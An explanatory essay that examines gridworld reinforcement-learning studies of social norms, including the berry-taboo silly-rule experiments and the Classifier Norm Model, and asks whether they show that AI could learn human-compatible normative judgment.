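# Do norms learned in gridworlds show that AI could acquire human-compatible normative judgment?

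## What is being inferred from gridworld norms?

A gridworld is a small two-dimensional simulated world in which artificial agents move from square to square and collect rewards. Since about 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at several universities have used gridworlds to study social norms. The agents in these studies start with no notion of a rule. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents learned to avoid a forbidden berry and to punish others for eating it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that settled on norms nobody had written for them.

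One might infer from results like these that advanced AI systems could learn human norms from what people object to, just as simulated agents learn norms from the punishments that other agents hand out. Similarly, Köster and colleagues think their approach may help show how to build artificial agents that can take part in human normative life.

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a formal version of trial and error. At each time step an agent receives an observation, usually the coloured pixels of the squares around it, and picks an action such as turning left, stepping forward or firing a beam at a neighbour. The simulation returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent is trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount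 factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the value in the berry study, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each for its own reward, so each has to adapt to the others' behaviour. Once some agents become good at punishing an act, the others get less reward for doing it and learn to avoid it.

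Vinitsky and colleagues use driving as an everyday example to explain their model. Suppose a driver overtakes a long queue and pushes in at the front, and someone in the next lane, who has lost no time by it, honks. The honk is a sanction, meaning a response that makes someone worse off for what they did. Sanctions range from a frown or a silence to exclusion or a fine. Since the violation did not harm the person honking, the honk is also third-party punishment. A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, which the group upholds through sanctions. The city has a norm against pushing in if its drivers generally regard it as unacceptable and generally sanction it. A newcomer could learn the norm just by noticing which manoeuvres draw honks.

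### Five steps that can fail separately

Between a gridworld and an AI system with sound judgment about human norms, the argument has to pass through five claims:

1. The simulation contains real norm learning, and not something simpler that resembles it.
2. The learning does not depend on the particular game in which it occurred.
3. A different kind of AI can do it too, such as an agent built on a large language model (a system trained to predict text).
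4. Human norms are the sort of thing that a system can learn this way.
5. What the system learns amounts to good judgment.

Evidence for any one of these is only weak evidence for the others. Agents might learn the norms in one berry game and fail to learn them in the next. Language-model agents might learn the norms of an artificial test community but not those of an office. Or they might learn the office's norms perfectly, including ones that a decent colleague would refuse to follow.

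The inference from gridworld norms to human-compatible judgment can fail on construct validity or external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which an experiment measures what it claims to measure. Here it depends on whether the simulation contains real norm learning and whether the end product deserves to be called judgment. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other agents, settings and tasks. Here it depends on whether the result carries over to other games, to language models and to human communities. Finding the same result in many more gridworlds would strengthen the case for other games, but it would not help settle whether the agents had acquired judgment.

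Construct validity is hard to settle because researchers disagree about what makes behaviour normative. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes counts compliance, enforcement and commentary (spoken approval and disapproval) as normative behaviours. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (2023), part of a debate with her, discusses fruit flies. Female flies that observe which males other females choose come to prefer males of the same colour, and the preference spreads into a local tradition. If socially learned conformity is enough for a norm, the flies have norms. If a norm also requires enforcement, the flies don't have norms, but a gridworld in which agents punish one another may still qualify. If commentary is required too, a gridworld without language doesn't qualify.

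The gaps in external validity are easier to see. The berry study trained populations of 12 agents, which Köster and colleagues write is too few to reflect human societies. They assume that larger populations would behave the same way and leave the test to future work. In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, an agent's colour shows any onlooker what work it last did. Their model also assumes that every agent knows which events are sanctions. Drivers can't be sure of this, since a honk may be a warning of danger, and other human sanctions can be even harder to read. In *Reading the Room*, a study of language-model agents, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, so the offender isn't told what the offence was.

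The rules about how to enforce norms, sometimes called metanorms, also vary substantially across societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026). The paper describes the mechanisms by which people adapt to these rules as still unknown. Anyone who expects a machine to learn human norms "in the same way" as people do is therefore relying on a process that scientists have only partly described.

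### Hadfield and Weingast's account of normative order

Both DeepMind studies take their idea of a norm from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) seeks to explain legal order through the actions of ordinary members of a group, who withdraw cooperation from a wrongdoer or damage the wrongdoer's reputation. It does not assume a central authority that imposes sanctions or people who are disposed to follow rules. *What Is Law?* (2012), also by Hadfield and Weingast, lists medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the medieval merchant guilds among the cases where legal order apparently existed with no central body to coerce anyone.

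The account begins with a classification scheme, the group's sorting of behaviours into punishable and not punishable. A legislature or a court may announce the scheme. In medieval Iceland, a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. In other groups, such as the honking drivers, an outsider has to work out the scheme from what people avoid and what they punish.

Punishment poses two problems. People need an incentive to punish, since it takes effort and may start a quarrel, and they have to punish the same things. The shared scheme addresses the second problem. Without it, some drivers would honk at those who push in and others at those who leave gaps, and a newcomer would learn only that people honk. The incentive is harder to explain. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell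 (2026) consider several explanations: an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, a further norm that obliges people to punish, and a wish to signal support for an order that might otherwise collapse. They call the question open.

When a group punishes reliably and consistently, self-interested members comply without needing to like rules, because they avoid what the group punishes. In the notation of the 2026 essay, a classification scheme is a function C that labels each action in each state as permissible or impermissible, and a sanctioning scheme σ specifies how each agent responds to violations. A pattern of behaviour that implements both schemes is an equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

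Enforcement can uphold a norm about anything. The same process that upholds a ban on theft can uphold a rule about which colour to wear to a funeral. The literature calls the funeral rule a "silly rule", meaning an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

This account appeals to people who work on AI because it assumes nothing about agents' psychology except that they pursue their own interests, so it can apply to people, software or a mixture of the two. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the berry study, relies on this. Compliance there means only that agents avoid what the scheme marks as punishable, and the modeller need not assume that they understand what a rule is. The experiments also go beyond the equilibrium argument,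 which shows that an order would hold once it existed, by testing whether agents that learn from scratch, by trial and error, would develop the behaviour that sustains it.

On Hadfield and Weingast's account, the claim that gridworld agents learn norms is fairly safe, but the claim that they acquire normative judgment is harder to support. If compliance requires only self-interest and reliable punishment, a simulation that produces compliance is no evidence of anything more. The ideas and much of the evidence also come from a small group of researchers. Hadfield is an author of the berry study, the 2026 essay and *Reading the Room*, so agreement among these works counts for less than agreement among independent researchers would.

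### Competence, compliance and judgment

The inference is about normative competence, which Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define in their 2026 essay as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future conduct accordingly. A newcomer who does not realise that the honk was meant for her fails at detection. If she thinks it was about her speed when it was about her lane, she fails at attribution and may adjust the wrong behaviour.

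They also propose a way to measure it. Let θ stand for a normative environment, made up of a classification scheme, a sanctioning scheme and the behaviour that goes with them. An agent is ε-competent over a distribution of such environments if its results come within ε of those it would achieve by knowing θ from the start. Some shortfall may be unavoidable, because if a rule can be discovered only by breaking it, even the best learner will do worse than an agent that already knew the rule. This definition measures competence by how well an agent copes across many communities without knowing beforehand which rules apply. An agent that has spent hundreds of millions of time steps in a single game with fixed taboos may have learned a great deal about that game, but its performance there may still be little evidence of its competence.

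Normative compliance, as distinct from competence, means following the community's norms and helping to uphold them, even where a violation would probably go unpunished. The proposed measure is "sanction regret", the (discounted) number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond those that occur in the equilibrium. The essay describes a competent agent as "effective" and a compliant one as "trustworthy". An agent can be competent without being compliant. For example, a driver may read a city's norms very well and use that knowledge to find the streets where nobody is watching.

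Normative judgment means assessing what ought to be done, including whether a sanction or a norm is itself justified. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell approach it through Adam Smith, who held that a moral person considers how an imagined "impartial spectator" would view the conduct in question. They treat the spectator as a metaphor for normative competence. But Smith's moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, not just being blamed, and an act can deserve blame even if nobody ever objects to it. Their two measures, competence and compliance, do not capture this because both take the community's classification as given. In a city where drivers honk at cyclists merely for being on the road, an agent that learned to honk at them too could score well on both measures. To show judgment, it would also have to recognize that the cyclists had done nothing wrong.

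### Why the inference is attractive

Developers mostly give language models their values during training, using people's ratings of a model's answers or a written set of principles as the target. Wynn and colleagues argue that a target fixed in this way cannot keep up with human norms. A community classifies almost everything its members might do, so it has a vast number of norms. Many are arbitrary, so general principles don't help anyone guess them. Norms also differ between groups and can change within a single episode of repeated interaction.

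The norms in training data can also become outdated. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) discusses a proposal to teach machines norms from text such as children's stories, and notes that stories even ten years old may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion. A robot that could not drop such norms quickly might help perpetuate them.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A salesperson for one prospective supplier sends emails with hostile remarks about a racial group or a political party. One community might want the agent to count the racial remarks against the supplier but ignore the political ones. Another might think a salesperson's opinions should not affect purchasing decisions, and a third might reject anyone who brings personal attacks into business. Instructions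 written in advance will not cover every such case, but an agent that could work out the local norm could act without a specific instruction.

All this makes norm learning desirable, but it doesn't show that norm learning works or that sanctions are the best way to teach norms. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell regard existing training methods as worth pursuing, and they also want communities to set up institutions that an agent could consult for a ruling when making a decision, which is closer to asking than to learning from punishment. Wynn and colleagues conclude from their tests that current language models lack normative competence.

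### What the experimenters themselves claimed

The gridworld researchers stopped well short of inferring that AI could acquire human-compatible normative judgment. In the berry study, Köster and colleagues set the content of the norms and rewarded the agents for punishing violators. "We have not shown proof that punishment will evolve", they write, and in the 2020 version they called it a clear limitation that the norms did not emerge from the agents. They mainly conclude that silly rules may persist in human societies partly because they give people practice at enforcement. DeepMind's announcement of the study (2022) presents it as a new way to model culture, expresses the hope that richer simulations might one day let policy-makers test a tax code before adopting it, and draws no conclusion about the values of advanced AI.

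Vinitsky and colleagues come closer to a claim about real machines, suggesting that their agent design, or a successor, could eventually be useful in systems that have to deal with human norms. They add that the design can only learn norms about behaviour that leaves a visible cue, and that they cannot fully explain how a group of these agents selects one norm over another. They also say that in some games the agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They count this last possibility as an advantage in a model of human society, because real societies have plenty of bad norms, but it would be a defect in a machine that has to follow the norms it learns.

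## What did agents learn from a taboo built into the game?

The berry study is a good first check on whether agents can really learn norms in a gridworld. Köster and colleagues fixed the norm and the reward for punishing violators in advance, so they could watch how agents came to enforce the norm and follow it. The agents still had to discover that punishing violators earned a reward, learn how to punish them, and work out which berries to avoid.

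### A poison that takes 100 steps to act

The world is a rectangle of 33 by 12 squares, scattered with berries of 24 colours. Each training run has a population of 12 agents, and eight of them spend 1,000 time steps in the world in each episode. An agent earns four points by moving onto a berry, and the berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them.

Pink berries are poisonous. Eating one has no effect for 100 steps. After that, every berry the agent eats earns one point instead of four. Only their colour distinguishes the poisonous berries, but pink berries stay poisonous throughout training, so an agent could in principle learn to avoid them.

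In practice this is very hard. Suppose an agent eats a pink berry at step 200 and then a dozen berries of other colours, each worth the usual four points. At step 300 it eats a blue one and gets only one point. The blue berry seems the most likely cause, and the pink one seems much less likely. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a reward or a loss is called the credit-assignment problem.

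The training method probably made the poison harder to discover. The networks learned from stretches of play 100 steps long, so a stretch that began with an agent eating the pink berry would end before the poison took effect. Agents that learned from longer stretches might have discovered the poison by themselves.

People face similar problems with food. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Latin American groups that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks generally can't explain the ash except as a tradition, but the custom protects the group as long as people keep it up.

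### What punishing costs and pays

Each agent can fire a beam at a neighbour. When the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In populations with a taboo, an agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in every other agent's view and stays marked until another agent hits it with the beam. An agent that hits a marked agent receives an extra 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

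An agent that breaks the taboo cannot see its own mark, so it has to learn what is forbidden from how the others treat it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that an agent that could see its mark would have no credit-assignment problem, because it would see itself change colour as it ate the berry.

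| Event | Agent that fires | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit on a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hit on an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

If p is the probability that the target is marked, a hit earns the agent that fires an average of 15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20 points. Punishing therefore gains points on average only when p is above 20/35, or about 57 per cent. The agents fire more or less at random at first, without calculating this, and training makes firing more likely in situations where it has earned points. Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, which is less than an agent gets from four berries, so a long chase may earn less than eating berries would.

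The group loses points on every hit, even when the target broke the taboo. A poisoned agent loses three points on each berry it eats, so a hit that loses the group 20 points makes up for that loss only if it prevents the poison from reducing the value of about seven berries. If the offender ate a harmless berry, the hit prevents no poisoning and does nothing directly to recover the 20 points.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

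- **No rules:** no berry is taboo, so nobody is ever marked and firing the beam always loses points.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry.

The researchers trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos and five in the condition without. Every population started from random networks and experienced only one condition. Comparing the conditions is therefore a proper experiment, since they differ only in which berries are forbidden.

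### Enforcement came before compliance

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall over training. In both conditions with taboos, it fell quickly because the beam imposed a large loss soon after an agent ate a taboo berry, when few other berries could have caused the loss. After the early learning, these populations also earned more in total than the populations without a taboo, even counting all the losses from punishment.

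All populations first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. The populations without rules learned this fastest, since hitting anyone only lost them points. In the other two conditions, hits on marked agents then rose steeply as the agents got better at enforcement. Later, both these hits and the number of taboo berries eaten declined, because the agents had begun to comply and there were fewer violators to punish.

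It makes sense that agents learned to obey the taboo after they learned to enforce it. While the others punish badly, an agent that eats a pink berry usually goes unpunished, or is punished so much later that the punishment is hard to connect with the berry. Agents can learn the taboo only when punishment is quick and reliable.

If this is right, populations that punished more early in training should have suffered less poisoning later. Köster and colleagues tested this by comparing punishment in the first fifth of training (200 million time steps) with time spent poisoned in the second fifth. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79 (p = 0.0004). With the silly rule added, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The 2021 manuscript suggests that the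 silly rule may have made a correlation harder to detect, because it raised early punishment in general and left less variation between populations.

Köster and colleagues also tested agents alone, because it is hard to tell what any single agent has learned in a crowded world where each one keeps reacting to the others. They took copies of each agent from 20 points in training and placed each copy in a small room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Then they timed how long each copy took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30 steps. The copies did not learn during these tests.

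Agents in both taboo conditions learned to avoid the poisonous pink berry, while agents trained without rules did not. Silly-rule agents also learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry. They avoided the poisonous berry more strongly than important-rule agents did and were quicker to fire at a marked agent. The link between early punishing and later avoidance appeared here too, with correlations of −0.86 (p < 0.0001) for the important rule and −0.46 (p = 0.085) for the silly rule.

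These tests are good evidence that individual agents learned the behaviour and that it is not just a side effect of the crowd. They also show that it carries over to a room the agents had never seen. They are weaker evidence that early punishment caused the later compliance. Some populations may have learned everything faster, which would lead them both to punish more early on and to avoid the poison sooner. A direct test would give some populations extra practice at punishing without giving them an extra taboo.

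The empty-room tests also never included an *unmarked* agent, so they can't show that an agent on its own would avoid hitting one. The evidence for that comes from the full game, where hits on unmarked agents became rare in both conditions with taboos.

### Why a pointless rule helped

The silly rule eventually improved compliance, even though it forbade a harmless berry and agents lost points punishing each other over it. At first, agents with two forbidden colours ate more taboo berries and were punished more often than agents in the important-rule populations. Their violations then fell faster and ended up lower, although they had twice as many taboo berries to eat.

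For part of training, the silly-rule populations also earned more points in total. Köster and colleagues split training into ten equal periods and compared the two conditions in each. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the silly rule gave a significant advantage in the fourth (p = 0.0005), fifth (p = 0.003) and sixth (p = 0.022) periods. Because running ten tests makes a chance result more likely, they applied a standard correction that lowers the threshold to 0.005, which only the fourth and fifth periods met. They report no significant gain in the other seven periods.

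Their explanation is that enforcing a rule and complying with it are different kinds of skill. To enforce a rule, an agent has to spot a marked neighbour, chase it, line up the beam and fire. These steps are the same whichever berry the neighbour ate, so practice enforcing one rule improves enforcement of every rule. Compliance has to be learned separately for each forbidden colour, because learning to avoid teal berries doesn't teach an agent to avoid pink ones.

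A second taboo produces more violations, which gives the agents more practice at enforcement. As they improve, they punish the eating of poisonous pink berries faster and more reliably, so agents learn to avoid the berries sooner. The second taboo should also help beginners, because when more agents carry a mark, a careless shot is more likely to hit one of them and earn a reward.

Köster and colleagues suggest in DeepMind's announcement that a conventional game-theory model would not have shown this. In such a model, "punish" is an option that a player can simply choose, so players can't get better at punishing through practice.

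But the game makes enforcement unusually easy to transfer. A marked agent looks the same whatever it ate, so an enforcer never has to recognise the violation itself. People do have to recognise it, and someone who is good at spotting a queue-jumper may not know that a guest has used the wrong fork.

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* offers some evidence that people can carry habits of punishment from one norm to another. In the study, 314 adults in Quebec said how they would react to 17 breaches of social norms, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. In 73 per cent of cases, they said they would do nothing. They then saw how other people had reacted to 22 different breaches, mostly with one type of punishment (gossip, avoidance or confrontation). When asked about the original 17 again, they chose that type more often than before.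 The parallel with the berry game is only partial, since the participants reported what they would do and were picking up a local style of punishment rather than a skill.

### How sturdy is the silly-rule effect?

The 2020 version of the study contains several tests that the published paper leaves out. Köster and colleagues varied the number of agents in an episode from six to ten, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28, and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. They expected the silly rule to help more when the poison was harder to identify and in denser groups, where agents see more violations and travel less to punish them. All three changes significantly affected the size of the benefit, and the effects tended to be in the predicted direction.

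But the pattern was not smooth. For example, the benefit was greatest with eight agents, the number used in the main experiment, so the published paper shows the effect at the most favourable of the five group sizes tested. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

Some populations with only the important rule also learned to punish accurately but later relapsed into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, which happened in no silly-rule population. Such relapses are common in deep reinforcement learning, and Köster and colleagues left open whether the extra practice had prevented them.

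The silly-rule populations lost their gain in points even though they avoided poison better throughout training. Avoiding poison is only part of the score, and the 2021 manuscript suggests that continuing losses from the useless taboo may have offset the benefit. Alternatively, agents may have dodged the poison clumsily, for instance by moving more slowly and gathering less. Köster and colleagues regard these drawbacks as a strong reason to doubt that silly rules are so useful in the real world. The rule also took little food away from agents, since those that obeyed both taboos could still eat berries of 22 other colours, and berries were never scarce.

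### Silly rules as a test of whether anyone is enforcing

The idea that silly rules might be useful predates the berry study. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) starts with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Much of this work has no practical purpose. The men use only dark feathers, keep the arrows warm in smoke, and carry far more than they need. On nine foraging trips recorded by ethnographers, they took 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and extra-long shafts, is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

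An AI system that learned arrow-making from the Awá might sensibly drop the steps that don't improve the arrow, but doing so would break their norms.

In this paper, a rule is important if following it benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. The taboo on pink berries isn't important by that definition, since the poison harms only the agent that eats it. The berry study uses a broader definition that counts any direct effect on welfare. This difference limits what the berry result can show, because an agent that avoids poison is doing what it would have done anyway had it known the facts. A norm against theft is more demanding because it requires people to give up something they want for the sake of others, and the berry game has no such norm.

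Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then built a model in which a group's members can learn from silly rules. The members all know the rules, but not what share of their fellow members, θ, will punish a violation. Each interaction pairs two members at random, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider follows the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains one point when the outsider complies and loses one otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses from the outsider's choice. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to signal that they will punish. Any member can leave for good and receive a payoff of zero.

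Leaving signalling costs aside, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. Membership is therefore worth having only if θ, the share of punishers in the group, is more than half. Members have to judge this from the bystanders they meet, and silly rules let them meet more bystanders with nothing at stake. When nine interactions in ten are silly, a member sees about ten bystanders for every important interaction. The silly interactions are added to the important ones and don't replace them. If signalling costs nothing, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the penalty for not knowing θ in advance shrinks to zero as the share of silly rules approaches 100 per cent.

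The next simulations used groups of 100 members, and signalling now reduced members' payoffs. In the first set, 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was confident of that figure, as if each had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Seeing one bystander fail to punish would lower a member's estimate only from 60 to 59 per cent. Members had little left to learn, so silly rules only reduced their payoffs, and groups with more silly rules lost more members and collapsed more often.

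The second set kept 60 per cent punishers, and members still began with an estimate of 60 per cent, but that estimate carried the weight of only two past encounters instead of 50. One bad experience would lower it to 40 per cent, below the point at which membership is worthwhile. Here silly rules helped, provided that signalling reduced members' payoffs only slightly. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules collapsed more often, and those that survived lost most of their members first.

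In the third set, enforcement really had broken down, and only 40 per cent were punishers. Groups with many silly rules now collapsed sooner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage too, since members of a failing group are better off leaving.

Agents learn different things from silly rules in the two studies. The members in the 2018 model already know how to punish and only have to estimate whether others will, while the berry agents have to learn what punishing is and how to do it. In both studies, silly rules help only while the agents still have something to learn, and only if the rules place little burden on them.

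The 2018 paper also raises a practical question about AI but leaves it to future research. If a large number of artificial agents joined a human community and ignored its silly rules, people would have fewer chances to see whether their neighbours still enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars on a motorway. A car that follows every important rule but ignores local driving etiquette might still make it harder for human drivers to tell whether the rules of the road are being enforced.

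### What this says about human rules

Neither study shows why human societies have silly rules. Köster and colleagues say that higher payoffs in a simulation are not enough reason to think that silly rules evolved for this purpose. To show that, someone would have to rule out that individuals who skip the silly rules do better than their neighbours and gradually replace them.

Other possible explanations are that silly rules are an easy way to show group membership, or that they survive because people inherit their customs as a package and can't tell which parts matter. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains silly rules without assuming they have any benefit. It treats norms as conventional patterns of sanctioning, which can form around almost anything. On that account, a community could have a silly rule about hats simply because frowning at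 hats caught on.

Whichever of these theories is right, silly rules are also useful for testing language models, because a model is unlikely to have seen a newly invented rule in its training data. *Reading the Room* uses 48 such rules, some of which require a model to replace an ordinary word with a made-up one, such as "because" with "brimble".

### The agents did not make the norms

The agents in the berry game learned to fire at neighbours of a certain colour and to avoid berries that had led others to fire at them. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, this is enough for a working normative order.

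However, the agents did not choose which berries were taboo, and the game gave them what Köster and colleagues call a "hefty" reward for punishing offenders. How much about punishing was left for the agents to learn is a separate question. Köster and colleagues say the study gives reason to ask where such rewards might have come from in human history, and they suggest several possibilities. Third-party punishment may have begun when people helped victims retaliate and earned their gratitude. Small groups may have joined forces against members who harmed the rest. Or people may have punished those who failed to punish, in which case even a slight tendency to copy others could have kept enforcement going. Köster and colleagues expect that their agents would also learn to punish non-punishers if the game marked those who let a violation pass, but they did not test this.

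These possibilities all concern the reward for punishing, and none explains why a group would forbid pink berries rather than blue ones. In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues say the next step is to show that particular norms can emerge among the agents themselves and can change when the environment does.

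## Can agents form norms that nobody wrote?

In the berry game, the researchers decided that pink berries were taboo. Vinitsky and colleagues did not specify which behaviour the agents in their games should punish. Instead, each agent learns to predict what its group punishes and earns a bonus for punishing the same things. If all the agents end up punishing the same behaviour, the norm against it will have come from their interactions. Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the Classifier Norm Model (CNM).

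### A record of every chance to punish

As in the berry game, agents punish one another by firing a beam. An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is close enough to hit. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. After each time step, every agent receives a list of all the opportunities that arose anywhere in the world. Each entry records who had the opportunity, who the potential target was, what the first agent could see, and whether it fired.

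Vinitsky and colleagues compare this list to a database of driving behaviour. Dashboard cameras would record every moment when one driver could have honked at another and whether she did, and any driver or self-driving car could consult the recordings. The agents share no other information. They cannot see one another's rewards or networks, just as competing car companies would not want to publish how their cars make decisions.

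Treating every unused opportunity to punish as approval is crude, since an agent may be too busy eating to fire. But this method gives the agents many examples of both approval and disapproval, which they need for the next step.

Each agent uses the record to train a second neural network, the classifier. The classifier takes a single image, the scene as the potential punisher saw it, and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. The higher p is, the more the scene resembles those in which agents fired. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error that grows quickly when a prediction is both confident and wrong:

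loss = −(average of log p over punished cases + average of log(1 − p) over unpunished cases)

If an agent fired, the loss for that case is about 0.1 if the classifier had output 0.9 and about 2.3 if it had output 0.1. Each round of training uses up to 32 punished cases and 1,024 unpunished ones. The formula averages the two kinds separately, so they carry equal weight even though punishment is rare.

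Finally, the design gives agents a motive to punish. When an agent hits another with its beam, it receives +α if its classifier's output for the scene was above 0.5, and −β if the output was below. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a pseudoreward, because it affects what the agent learns but does not count towards its score in the game. An agent gets no pseudoreward for not firing. The classifier's output also feeds into the network that chooses the agent's actions, so the agent can learn to fire when the output is high.

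### How a small difference becomes a group pattern

Suppose that agents who have done no work lately look grey and that all other agents have some other colour. Early in training the agents fire more or less at random. By chance, grey agents make up 40 per cent of the punished cases and 30 per cent of the unpunished ones. (These numbers are invented.)

If the classifier can use only colour, its loss for grey agents is −(0.4 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)). This is smallest when 0.4/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The same calculation for the other colours gives 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46.

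| Target's colour | Share of punished cases | Share of unpunished cases | Classifier output | Pseudoreward for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 40% | 30% | 0.57 | +α |
| Any other | 60% | 70% | 0.46 | −β |

These figures may reflect only a tiny difference in treatment. If agents fire at 3 per cent of their opportunities, the shares in the table imply that they fire at grey agents about 4 per cent of the time and at others about 2.6 per cent. A classifier that learned these raw frequencies would output 0.04 for grey agents and would never label anyone as punishable. With equal weighting, the output rises above 0.5 whenever the group punishes a colour more often than average, however low the average is.

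The threshold then turns outputs of 0.57 and 0.46 into a full bonus and a full penalty. Agents learn to fire at grey targets more and at others less, so grey agents might now make up 80 per cent of the punished cases in the record and 28 per cent of the unpunished ones. That would raise the output to 0.74. Each agent has its own classifier, but all the classifiers learn from the same record, so the agents come to favour the same targets. Eventually a grey agent is hit so often that it does better by doing some work.

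Vinitsky and colleagues describe this as a bandwagon effect. It would work equally well in the opposite direction, because nothing in the formulas favours a useful norm over a useless or harmful one. If grey agents had happened to make up 30 per cent of the punished cases and 40 per cent of the unpunished ones, the classifier would have output 0.43 for grey and 0.54 for the other colours, and agents would have earned a bonus for punishing those who worked.

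In the actual games, the early differences may not be pure chance. A hit puts a rival out of action for a while, so agents competing for food have a selfish reason to fire. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first regularities the classifier picks up could be as simple as firing at rivals for food or at agents of a particular colour.

### Two games about shared work

*Allelopathic Harvest* takes place in a field with 384 sites where berries can grow. The berries are red, green or blue, and any of the 16 agents can replant a site in another colour. Eight agents earn two points for a red berry and one for any other. The other eight earn two points for a green berry and one for any other, so no agent prefers blue.

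The group does best when the whole field is one colour, because the chance that a berry grows at a site is proportional to the number of sites of that colour. If the three colours occupy fractions r, g and b of the field, total growth is proportional to r² + g² + b². A field with a single colour therefore produces berries three times as fast as a field split equally. Most of this gain comes after one colour has more than half the sites. When one colour has half and the others have a quarter each, growth is only an eighth faster than with equal shares. When one colour has 80 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, growth is about twice as fast as with equal shares.

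This gives the agents two problems, which Vinitsky and colleagues call the start-up problem and the free-rider problem. The start-up problem is settling on one colour. If one agent turns a site red and another turns it green again, both have wasted their time. The free-rider problem is that planting takes time away from eating, so each agent would rather leave the planting to the others.

*Clean Up with Startup Problem* poses the same two problems in a different setting. Agents earn a point for each apple they eat, and apples grow only if the agents clean up pollution. There are two types of pollution, and cleaning both equally is no better than not cleaning at all. The agents have to concentrate on one type and share the work.

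In both games, a first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark on it. A second hit within 50 steps takes ten points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

An agent's colour shows what work it last did. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents start out grey, take on the colour of any berry they plant, and may turn grey again when they eat. In Clean Up, an agent turns grey if it eats 21 apples in a row without cleaning. Grey therefore usually indicates a free-rider, but agents that had done their share could also turn grey once a field is nearly all one colour and there is little left to replant.

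In early trials, the agents reacted to this by replanting berries rapidly just to keep their own colour. Vinitsky and colleagues then made agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform, and the problem went away. Because punishment depended on looking idle, the agents in the early trials had learned to avoid looking idle, even when the extra planting did the group no good.

The sizes of the bonus and penalty also differed between the games. In Allelopathic Harvest, the bonus α was 0.2 and the penalty β was 0.4, both small compared with the one or two points for a berry. In Clean Up, α was 1 and β was 2, so an approved hit earned an agent as much as an apple. Vinitsky and colleagues chose these values after trying three pairs in the first game and two in the second.

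### What the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 CNM groups in Allelopathic Harvest and ten in Clean Up, and compared them with groups that used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier or pseudoreward. In both games the CNM groups collected more points from food, excluding pseudorewards. The extra food therefore outweighed the time and points that agents lost through punishment. The results appear as learning curves, and the text does not include a figure for the size of the gain.

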